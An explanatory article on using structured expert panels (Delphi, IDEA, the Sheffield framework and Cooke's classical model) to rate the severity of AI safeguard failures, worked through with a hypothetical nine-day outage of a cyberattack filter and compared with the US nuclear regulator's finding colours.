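# Structured expert elicitation for rating the severity of AI safeguard failures

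## Why a severity rating needs a risk estimate, and what experts could supply

Structured expert elicitation is a method for getting numerical estimates from experts when there is too little data to calculate them. Organisers ask a panel a fixed set of questions, record each expert's estimates and how uncertain they are, and combine the answers using a documented procedure. Analysts have used it in nuclear safety, environmental risk assessment and political science. More recently, researchers have tried it on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models currently available.

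Developers protect frontier AI models with safeguards such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Sometimes a safeguard does not work, a user gets around it, or an engineer switches it off by mistake. Once an inspector, an outside evaluator or the developer has documented such a failure, it is called a finding, and somebody has to assign it to a severity band, one of a few ordered levels such as low to critical. A low rating might lead to a patch and a note in the file, and a critical rating to a halt in service. A nuclear inspector rating a finding can often use a risk model, an explicit account of how events lead to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. Nobody has a tested risk model for frontier AI, and it is an open question how far a panel of experts can substitute for one.

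### A filter that was off for nine days

Suppose a developer runs a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. A configuration error turns it off for a tenth of the model's traffic, and nine days pass before an engineer notices. The developer has kept the logs, so it runs the unfiltered requests through the repaired filter, which flags 4,000 requests from 600 accounts.

That gives the size of the gap but very little information about its severity. Many of the 600 account holders will be students, security staff testing their own systems, or people with harmless questions that the filter would have wrongly blocked. Estimating how many meant harm requires judgement. Even the one-tenth figure needs care, because an attacker's chance of reaching the unfiltered path depends on how the system routes requests. If it routes every request at random, someone who sends the same request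 20 times has an 88% chance of reaching that path at least once. If it permanently assigns each account to one path, nine in ten attackers never reach it.

The finding also requires an estimate of what the gap gave attackers beyond what they could have got by rewording the request until it got past a working filter, or by using another developer's model. This is narrower than uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can achieve because of access to an AI model. A model can provide a great deal of uplift even if a nine-day failure of one filter adds hardly any.

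The likelihood and size of the harm come last. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of an AI-assisted attack into the number of actors, the number of attempts each actor makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. Here are two sets of invented values for the nine-day gap, both compatible with the logs.

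| Quantity | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts belonging to real attackers | 2 | 40 |
| Attacks each of them then attempts | 3 | 10 |
| Rise in the chance of success because of the gap | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Damage from one success | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Expected added damage | $300 | $40 million |

The two totals differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and reading the logs further will not remove most of that difference. An expected value also does not show whether there is a small chance of a very large loss, so Murray and colleagues would model such extreme cases separately.

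### How the nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given its reactor findings colours since 2000. A backup pump that would not have started usually hurts nobody at the time, so the colour cannot rest on damage done. It rests on how much the fault added to the yearly frequency of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. A second yardstick, the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity, has thresholds ten times lower. These are the bands in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter in force since 18 May 2026:

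| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1 million | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | Low | Above green, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above green, up to 1 in 1 million |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above white, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above white, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

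"Added" means above the plant's normal level of risk. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) explains how a fault of a few days becomes a yearly figure. Analysts take a weighted average of the core damage frequency with the fault and without it, weighting each by its share of the year, and then subtract the normal frequency. This comes down to:

added frequency = share of the year with the fault × (frequency with the fault − normal frequency)

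Suppose, with invented figures again, that a plant's normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year and that losing a certain pump raises it to 20 in 100,000. If the pump is out for nine days, or about 2.5% of a year, the added frequency is 0.025 × 19 in 100,000, a little under 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If the pump were out for 90 days, the finding would be yellow, and for a full year, red. An analyst who was off by a factor of two in the nine-day case would still rate the finding white. The NRC intends the bands to be wide enough to absorb some variation in the assumptions.

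Inspectors screen out the clearly green findings themselves. For the rest, risk analysts run the detailed evaluation and a panel of NRC managers assigns a preliminary colour. The plant's operator can contest that colour at a public conference or in writing. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

The figures inside the brackets come from a computer model of the individual plant, and what makes such a model believable is mostly the record behind it. As Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, explains, the NRC's software draws on databases of how equipment and operators have performed, and federal rules oblige plant owners to report events. A sister programme to the colour ratings has worked through these reports for decades. By Lochbaum's count it evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, and put only 262 of them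 above a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. Three exceeded one in ten. Among those was the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which a worker started while using a candle to look for air leaks. It damaged the cables for all of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, and staff kept the core covered with improvised power connections to other pumps. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at 39% if another fire were to disable as much. (Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the programme useless in practice, because its results arrive after the repairs.)

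Still, this record is a better test of the model's parts than of the whole model. Core damage is too rare for anyone to check a figure like 1 in 100,000 a year by counting accidents. NRC staff call the models approximations and "thinking frameworks", whose built-in assumptions a knowledgeable person should be able to accept or challenge. For some kinds of finding, the agency has no such calculation and relies on its staff's expert judgement.

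### What is missing for AI

In the nine-day case the share of the year is the easy part. What a developer lacks is the bracket.

AI has no agreed counterpart to core damage, a single bad outcome that everyone agrees to count. Murray and colleagues measure cyberattacks in dollars of economic damage, a unit that would fit a biological attack or a loss of control over a model badly. AI also has nothing like the model of an individual plant. Murray and colleagues describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as "still in its infancy". They have tested their own method in depth only on cyber offence, and they are still looking for real-world outcomes to check its predictions against. That search is hard because AI models and attacks are changing at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell which change in one caused which change in the other. Reactor analysts have much less of this problem.

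Failure rates are missing too. When the NRC's analysts rate a failed pump, they assume the rest of the plant is in its normal state, so they need to know what that state is. To rate the filter the same way, analysts would need to know how often account monitoring catches an attacker whom the filter let through. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as severely limited, since many are recent and some have no sustained record of use. Tests of what models can do are far more common, but capability is only one part of risk, and the same review finds little guidance on how to use the test results in a risk model.

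Outcome data might make up for some of this, but it is sparse. The public incident databases that Ziosi and colleagues discuss are incompatible with one another and depend on voluntary reports, whereas plant owners have to report. Murray and colleagues also find little data on realised harm traceable to the use of AI.

Even with good records, a filter failure would also differ from a pump failure because it can change the rate that an analyst would like to look up. A failed filter may well attract more attackers once word gets around, whereas a failed pump does not make a pipe more likely to burst.

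### Three jobs for experts

Experts could help in three quite different ways, and skill in one is weak evidence of skill in another.

Experts could estimate the missing values in a model that somebody else has built. For the nine-day finding, an expert might estimate how many of the 600 accounts belonged to attackers, or how much the gap raised the chance that an attack succeeds. If two experts differ by a factor of 50 on the number of attackers and agree on everything else, the developer knows what to investigate. A sceptic can also recompute the result with a different number. But errors multiply, so four estimates that are each three times too high give a result 81 times too high. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor nearer nine, which is still about the width of a whole white or yellow band.

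Experts could build the model, deciding which attackers to consider, which steps an attack needs and which other safeguards stand behind the filter. Murray and colleagues pruned a list of 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and asked cybersecurity experts to check the choice of scenarios. Experts would also have to judge how finely to divide an attack. According to Murray and colleagues, small steps are easier to estimate one by one, but a detailed model will leave out routes that experts might have implicitly allowed for if asked about the attack as a whole. Such omissions are hard to detect afterwards because the experts' uncertainty ranges don't account for routes missing from the model.

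Experts could also skip the model and choose a severity band directly, by reading the file, discussing it and voting. This is the fastest option and the most likely in practice. The NRC has a similar procedure for choosing a colour by qualitative criteria, and raters can refer to existing severity scales, including one for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) that appeared in 2026. But two experts can agree on "high" for opposite reasons, one expecting many small thefts and the other fearing a single attack on a power grid. And unless someone has defined "high" by a quantity, no later event can show that the panel was wrong.

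That last point matters for trust, because the usual test of an expert needs answers that can turn out right or wrong. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated expert gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. To measure calibration, organisers use seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the organisers already know or soon will. A cybersecurity panel might be asked what share of last year's ransomware victims paid. Seed questions work best when experts are filling gaps, because the seed questions and the gaps call for the same kind of answer. They work less well for this in AI than in older fields, because there are few records of actual harm, so the questions with known answers will tend not to closely resemble the one the panel has to settle.

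Good calibration is also not enough. An expert who estimates the damage from the nine-day gap at between $300 and $40 million may be honest about the uncertainty, but a range that wide does not rule out any severity band.

Anchoring and groupthink can both make a panel look more certain than its members' separate knowledge warrants, and much of the structure in structured elicitation exists to limit them. Anchoring is the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. If the developer's incident memo opens by putting the probable damage at $10,000, the experts who read it will tend to stay near that figure, even if they think it is far too low. Groupthink is agreement that people reach through pressure or deference rather than evidence, as when the most senior person speaks first and the rest find reasons to agree.

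### Expert panels in the EU Code of Practice

European rules already leave room for such panels. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's section on severe risks, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models.

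Under Measure 3.1 of that chapter, developers who sign the Code gather background information on each severe risk. "Expert interviews and/or panels" are one of eight suggested methods, alongside literature reviews, incident data and forecasts. The Code calls this information model-independent, meaning that it is not specific to one AI model. A panel used this way therefore informs a developer's general view of a risk. Rating a particular failure is a further step, which the measure does not mention. It also does not specify how to choose, question or score the experts.

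Measures 3.3 and 3.4 of the Code then require signatories to model the risk and to estimate the probability and severity of harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word, and the Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples. A developer could therefore meet the Code's requirements on format by having experts name a band directly.

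Time may be the tighter constraint. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, signatories must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that it was involved. A panel could inform that report only if the developer had recruited and tested its members before the failure.

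## How expert panels are run

Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework are three established ways of running a panel. In all three, experts answer alone before they learn what anyone else thinks. Members of a Delphi panel never meet, members of an IDEA panel discuss the question and then answer alone again, and members of a Sheffield panel have to agree on one answer. No procedure helps much if members interpret the question differently, so organisers start by working on the wording.

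### A question with one meaning

Suppose the developer in the nine-day case asks its panel, "How likely is it that attackers exploited the filter gap?" One expert might count anyone who asked for malicious code as an attacker, while another counts only people who went on to break into a system. "Exploited" could mean that someone noticed the gap and used it on purpose, or just that they got an answer the filter would have blocked. If the experts reply 5%, 40% and 90%, they may agree on all the facts but be answering different questions, and the average of their replies would not answer any of them.

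Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise organisers to specify the time, place, units and method of investigation in their questions. They prefer questions about counts to questions about percentages, because people misread counts less often, and they want at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, to check the draft. Decision analysts use an older test, in which a question needs more work if it could not be answered by a clairvoyant who can see everything that has happened or will happen but cannot ask what the question means.

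The developer might ask this instead:

> Two outside investigators will separately read the full history of the 600 flagged accounts, from 30 days before the gap to 30 days after it. How many of the 600 will both investigators class as preparing to break into a computer system without its owner's permission?

The answer is a whole number from 0 to 600, and the developer will know it within weeks. But it counts only the attackers whom investigators can recognise, and a careful attacker may leave nothing suspicious in the history. Organisers often face this trade-off. They can score answers about what an investigation will find, but the severity of the gap depends on what the account holders did, so asking about both is probably worthwhile.

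The effect of the gap on an attack's chance of success is harder to ask about, because nobody can observe the same attackers with the filter on. The organisers can still ask for counts. They can ask the panel to imagine 1,000 attackers like those in the flagged group and estimate how many would have broken into their target within 90 days, first if the filter had worked throughout and then with the gap. The experts can then debate whether the figures are 50 and 52 or 50 and 70, which is more useful than debating whether the gap "significantly" helped the attackers.

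Whoever sets the severity bands, not the panel, has to decide beforehand whether a $5 million theft counts as "high" or "critical". That is a value judgement, and Hemming and colleagues reserve structured elicitation for questions of fact.

### Delphi

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force relied on for research. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment that RAND had run about ten years earlier. RAND's original report appeared in 1951 and stayed top secret for a decade, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

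Seven experts, four of them economists, chose the best industrial targets for a Soviet attack on the United States and estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by three quarters. They filled in five questionnaires, roughly one a week. After the first, the organisers interviewed each expert about the reasoning behind the estimate and asked for a breakdown by industry.

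The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1 between the highest and lowest. Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, gives the final range as 167 to 360, a ratio of about 2 to 1, with the median (the middle answer) rising from 200 to 276. Brown (1968), in the RAND paper *Delphi Process*, puts the final ratio at about 3 to 1.

The seven experts had nearly agreed on how many bombs it would take, but not on what the bombs should hit. Brown notes that their lists of targets were quite distinct and that steel was the only industry on all of them. There was also no known right answer to check their estimates against.

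Brown explains the standard procedure with a more peaceful question, the size of the world's population in 2000:

1. Each expert writes down an estimate, and also rates their own competence on this question compared with the others in the set.
2. The organisers send back the median and the interquartile range, which is the span covering the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise their estimates, and they give reasons. In Brown's example, some expected birth control to spread quickly, and others expected medicine to lower death rates.
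3. The organisers send the new median and range with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates. The experts say which arguments they find unconvincing, and why.
4. The organisers summarise the counter-arguments, and everyone gives a final estimate.

The median of the final estimates is the panel's answer. Nobody learns who gave which estimate or argument. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) treats anonymity as one of the method's three basic features, along with controlled feedback and using a statistical summary as the group's opinion.

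The design is meant to reduce groupthink. Brown lists the usual problems of a committee: a dominant and persuasive member, the desire for the group's approval, and reluctance to abandon a publicly stated opinion. Experts who answer anonymously and in writing can change a number without hurting their reputation.

Delphi organisers use repeated rounds to reduce disagreement among experts. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes how they invite experts whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. Experts who are wrong but near the middle get no such invitation. Everyone also sees the group's median before answering again, so a procedure meant to reduce one bias may increase another, anchoring. A narrower spread is therefore weak evidence of a better answer. Brown reports that in a small 1964 RAND test with almanac questions,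 the group that received feedback converged more than a control group but was no more accurate.

### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. The main change is that the experts talk to one another. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Murray and colleagues follow it in their AI risk models.

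Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. They are wary of picking the most eminent people, because age, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. Before the first round, panel members may consult any source and anyone except each other.

Each expert then answers a question in four parts. For the 600 accounts, they would be:

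1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

Experts set the lower and upper limits before giving a best guess, because those who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when setting the limits. Starting with the limits also makes them think about how the number could turn out very low or very high. The words "realistically" and "plausible" are meant to discourage a safe but useless answer such as 0 to 600. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which people rarely believe.

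If the question is about the probability of a single event, organisers drop the fourth part. Otherwise they would be asking experts how probable it is that a probability lies in a certain range, which few people can answer sensibly.

Experts will choose different confidence levels, so analysts convert all the ranges to a common one, typically 80% or 90%, by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

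new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × common level / stated level

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × common level / stated level

An expert might give a lowest value of 5 accounts, a highest of 50, a best estimate of 15, and 60% confidence in the range. Stretching the range to a common confidence level of 80% increases the distance from the best estimate to the lowest value from 10 to about 13, and the distance to the highest value from 35 to about 47, so the range becomes roughly 2 to 62. If the same expert had been only 50% confident, the new lowest value would be −1, and the analyst would set it to zero. The method is crude, but its main purpose is to let the panel compare ranges on one chart, and experts can correct their stretched range in the next round if they think it misrepresents them.

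The chart shows everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the true number that high or that low. The discussion is meant to reveal whether members read the question differently, and to let them share evidence and test each other's reasoning, not to bring them to agreement. Hemming and colleagues also advise organisers to hold back background material until this stage, so that it does not anchor the first estimates. In the nine-day case, organisers would withhold the developer's memo, with its $10,000 damage figure, until everyone had answered once.

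After the discussion, each expert answers again in private, so anyone who went along with the group in the meeting can give a different answer. The organisers then average the lowest, highest and best estimates separately. Hemming and colleagues want organisers to publish the individual final answers next to the averages, so that any remaining disagreement is on record.

In one real example, discussion made a large difference. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.50 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The example supports holding a discussion, though somewhat less strongly than it seems to, because the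 median of the first-round answers was already no higher than 0.50.

Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the panel itself. At that pace, a panel would finish well within the NRC's 255 days, but it would miss the Code of Practice's five-day deadline even if its members were recruited in advance.

### The Sheffield framework

Statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, for a small group of experts who meet with a trained facilitator. The panel is meant to produce a full probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely every possible value is. A risk model can use this curve directly, but an analyst needs to make further assumptions to draw one from IDEA's three averages.

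In the Sheffield approach, experts start from a shared dossier of evidence, which they have had the chance to check and add to. This is nearly the opposite of IDEA's advice to hold back background material. Sharing the dossier makes it less likely that experts differ only because one of them missed a document, but any misleading figure in it will reach all of them.

Each expert then makes private judgements, usually starting with the lowest and highest plausible values to guard against anchoring and overconfidence. The expert next gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and then splits each half in two in the same way. Someone who gives 8, 15 and 30 for the number of attackers considers four outcomes equally likely: fewer than 8, 8 to 15, 15 to 30, and more than 30. This can be easier than naming a percentage, because the expert only has to decide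 which of two bets they prefer.

The facilitator draws a curve of each expert's judgements, shows all the curves to the group, and asks the members to explain their differences. The facilitator then asks the group to make a second set of judgements together, based on what a rational impartial observer would believe after reading the dossier and listening to the whole discussion. The experts are not expected to end up with the same opinion.

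Suppose three experts expect about 5 attackers among the accounts and two expect about 40. The three have better evidence on most points, but they cannot rule out that skilled attackers spread their requests over many innocent-looking accounts. An observer might lean towards the low figure and still leave a fair chance of 40 or more. All five can accept that view without conceding. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's judgements and tells them some of what it implies, such as a 5% chance of more than 60 attackers. If that seems wrong to the group, they adjust the curve. The result is the curve they accept, and their disagreement shows mainly in its width.

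Asking what an imaginary observer would think is meant to stop experts from clinging to their first estimates. The private round and the facilitator are meant to keep a dominant member in check, but the last step still takes place in front of colleagues, where groupthink is most likely. The result is also harder for outsiders to check than an average, which they can recompute from the individual answers, because it depends on what five people decided an observer would think. A regulator who receives a Sheffield curve from a developer would therefore need good minutes of the meeting, and preferably a facilitator whom the developer does not employ.

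### Turning five answers into one

Delphi and IDEA panels end with several estimates and a rule for combining them. The choice of rule hardly matters when the estimates are close together, but it matters more for rare harms, because estimates of those are seldom close.

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that somebody used an answer from the nine-day gap in an attack that caused at least $1 million of damage. Their estimates are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, so the highest is 100 times the lowest. The analysts could take the ordinary average, the median, or the average on a log scale, which means multiplying the five numbers and taking the fifth root. On a log scale, an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. The table also shows what happens if the expert with the lowest or highest estimate gives a more extreme one.

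| Rule | The five answers | Highest answer is 40%, not 10% | Lowest answer is 0.001%, not 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 2.56% | 8.56% | 2.54% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average on a log scale | 0.72% | 0.96% | 0.29% |

If the developer's "high" band starts at 1%, this finding counts as high under the ordinary average but not under the other two rules, even though the experts' opinions are the same.

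A decent argument for the ordinary average is that if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the average is exactly the probability one should hold. It is also the right figure for calculating expected damage. For a loss of $10 million, it gives an expected damage of $256,000, compared with $72,000 when averaging on the log scale and $50,000 with the median. The drawback is that the most worried expert's estimate makes up nearly four-fifths of the total, so the result is close to that estimate divided by five.

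Averaging on a log scale makes more sense for quantities that people tend to misjudge by some multiple, such as the number of attackers. For small probabilities, it gives a lot of influence to anyone who submits a very low estimate. If the lowest of the five estimates had been one in a billion, the result would have dropped from 0.72% to about 0.05%, and an estimate of zero would have made it zero. This is a serious weakness because some panel members may work for the developer whose failure they are rating.

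Exaggerated answers in either direction have little effect on the median, but it is less stable than it appears in the table. If the expert who said 0.5% drops out, the median of the remaining four answers is 1.1%, halfway between 0.2% and 2%, and the finding's rating rises to high.

For severity ratings, the ordinary average seems the safest default, because missing a serious failure is usually worse than investigating a minor one. It matters more, though, that the organisers choose the rule before they see the answers. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that analysts rarely have any validation for the rule they pick, which invites suspicion that their own preferences shaped the result. If the severity band changes with the rule, as it does here, the organisers should report that the panel is split between two bands.

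Averaging experts' ranges can produce a result that none of them believes. If one expert is sure there were 1 to 3 attackers and another is sure there were 40 to 60, averaging their limits, as IDEA's analysts normally do, gives a range of about 20 to 32, which both experts consider impossible. Averaging the probabilities instead would leave half the weight on each range, making it clear that the panel has two theories. The IDEA guide by Hemming and colleagues uses averaged limits because the method is simple and panel members understand it. The guide also cites two large re-analyses of past panels, drawing on 73 studies in all, in which that method did poorly compared with averaging the experts' fitted distributions.

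So far every expert has had the same weight. Equal weighting works best when the experts are varied enough for their errors to cancel, but many people find it hard to trust because the least informed expert counts as much as the best. Performance weighting is meant to address this objection by giving more weight to experts who did better on seed questions.

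## Cooke's classical model, with a rating worked through

The best-known form of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. It is named after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against data. The experts answer alone and don't have to agree on their answers, but they must agree beforehand on the formula that will combine them. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, treat this as the only consensus the method needs.

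This example applies the formula to the nine-day filter failure, using three invented experts, A, B and C. A real panel would need more experts, but three keeps the arithmetic short.

### Scoring calibration

Before the panel considers the filter, each expert answers ten seed questions, such as what share of last year's ransomware victims paid the ransom. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile, an even chance that it is below the 50th, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95th.

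These numbers cut the scale into four intervals, and the expert has in effect given them the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analysts, who know the true answers, count how many fall into each interval and divide by the number of questions, N. This gives the observed shares, s. If the expert is well calibrated, s should be close to p, and the analysts measure the gap between them as follows:

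I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an interval with no hits adds zero to the sum. I is zero when the shares match exactly, and it increases as the difference between them grows.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some gap through bad luck. The analysts therefore work out how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large. With many independent questions, 2N × I follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (3 because any three of the shares determine the fourth). So:

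calibration score = chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I

The score runs from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the expert's hits would be very surprising if the stated probabilities were right.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
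| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4.74 | 0.19 |

B gave each range a 90% chance of containing the truth, but six of the ten missed. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. A has the highest score possible on ten questions. A perfect match with ten questions would need half a question in each outer interval, so nobody can score 1 with fewer than 20 questions, as Hanea and Nane point out.

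### Scoring information

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, so very wide ranges score badly. To calculate it, analysts first fix a full range for the question. For a percentage, this can be 0 to 100. Otherwise it runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretched if necessary to include the true answer, with a margin of usually 10% at each end. They spread the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals and compare the result with probability spread evenly over the full range:

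information on one question = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Each r is the share of the full range that the interval covers. The expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

Hanea and Nane calculate scores for answers given as percentages, which would fit the ransomware question. An answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and an answer of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. An answer of 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15 because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17, even though its 90% range is three times as wide as 40 to 60.

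The true answer barely affects the information score, so experts can raise it by moving their percentiles closer together. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, because the most extreme answers set the full range. A score of 1.1 on one panel is therefore not comparable with 1.1 on another.

### From scores to weights

The weight is the product of the two scores, provided the expert's calibration reaches a chosen cutoff:

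unscaled weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below the cutoff

Dividing each result by the total makes the weights add up to 1. With a cutoff of 0.05, the three experts come out like this:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

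B's ranges are by far the most informative, but B would have a weight of only 0.4% even without the cutoff. Calibration nearly always affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores vary much more. In the 322 experts' results that Hanea and Nane plot from older studies, the highest information score is about 15 times the lowest. On a single panel, the best calibration score can be several hundred thousand times the worst.

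The analysts then combine the experts' probability distributions:

pooled distribution = the sum of each expert's weight × that expert's distribution

This averages probabilities and not the limits of ranges, so two conflicting theories can both survive in the pool.

A cutoff of 0.05 is a convention borrowed from significance testing. In the full version of the method, analysts try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff. They score each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the pool with the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves very few experts. A study of whether Asian carp could establish themselves in Lake Erie had 11 experts, nine of whom had calibration scores above 0.05. According to the *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, the optimised pool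 gave all the weight to one expert, whose calibration score was 0.76. Two others had a higher product of calibration and information, but their calibration scores, 0.62 and 0.53, were below the optimised cutoff.

The benefit of such sharp selection is doubtful. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested their pooled judgements on new questions. Weights without a cutoff reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weighting. Optimised weights, which relied almost entirely on one or two experts, improved little or not at all on equal weighting.

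### Why honest answers pay in the long run

Some scoring rules encourage exaggeration. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes one that rewards experts in proportion to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. An expert who thinks an attack is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for saying so, but 0.70 for claiming to be certain of it. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

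The classical model's weights have this property in the limit, as the number of seed questions grows. Suppose an expert tries to gain weight by giving narrow 90% ranges that they privately think are only 70% likely to contain the truth. If the expert's private expectations are right, three in ten true answers will fall outside the ranges, and I will be about 0.15 however many questions there are. But the calibration score depends on N times I, so it keeps falling as N grows. It is about 0.38 with 10 questions, 0.03 with 30 and one in a million with 100. The narrower ranges add perhaps 0.4 to the information score, which cannot make up for the loss in calibration.

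The calibration score of an honest expert with accurate beliefs does not decline in this way. With many questions, it is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about a half. The cutoff reduces the exaggerator's tiny weight to zero. Cooke's theory requires a cutoff for this reason but does not specify its level.

Analysts could also search directly for the weights that give the pool its best score on the seed questions. Cooke rejects this because those weights generally do not reflect how well the individual experts did, so an expert would have no reason to think that answering honestly earns more weight.

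With ten questions, the incentive to report honestly is weaker than the theory suggests. An expert with bell-shaped beliefs and an information score of 1 would gain a few per cent in expected score by reporting 85% ranges as 90% ranges, though a gain that small gives them little reason to cheat.

A more serious problem for severity ratings is that the incentive applies only to questions that somebody scores. An expert who works for the developer could answer all ten seed questions honestly, earn a large weight and then understate the damage from the filter failure. Nobody may ever learn the true damage. Organisers can mix the seed questions with the real ones, but Hanea and Nane expect experts to recognise some of the seed questions about the past. Seed questions about figures due to appear soon are harder to spot. A rule on conflicts of interest is probably better protection than any scoring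 formula against experts with the most to gain from a low rating.

### Rating the nine-day failure

The experts now give their probabilities for four severity bands. The last two rows combine these probabilities. The first of them gives each expert a weight of one third, and the second uses weights of 0.76 for A, 0 for B and 0.24 for C.

| | Low | Moderate | High | Severe | High or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
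| A | 50% | 35% | 13% | 2% | 15% |
| B | 2% | 8% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Equal weighting | 27% | 28% | 23% | 22% | 45% |
| Performance weighting | 45% | 36% | 16% | 3% | 19% |

Under equal weighting, B contributes 30 of the 45 percentage points. Removing B cuts the estimated chance of a high or severe failure by more than half, and that of a severe failure by a factor of eight. If a severe failure does far more damage than any other, the expected damage also falls by nearly a factor of eight.

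A real panel should avoid one shortcut in this example, where the seed questions asked for percentiles of a quantity but the rating required probabilities of categories. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two, and they see no reason to assume that someone who is good at one kind of task is good at another. They cite two studies in which experts who did better at giving percentiles tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

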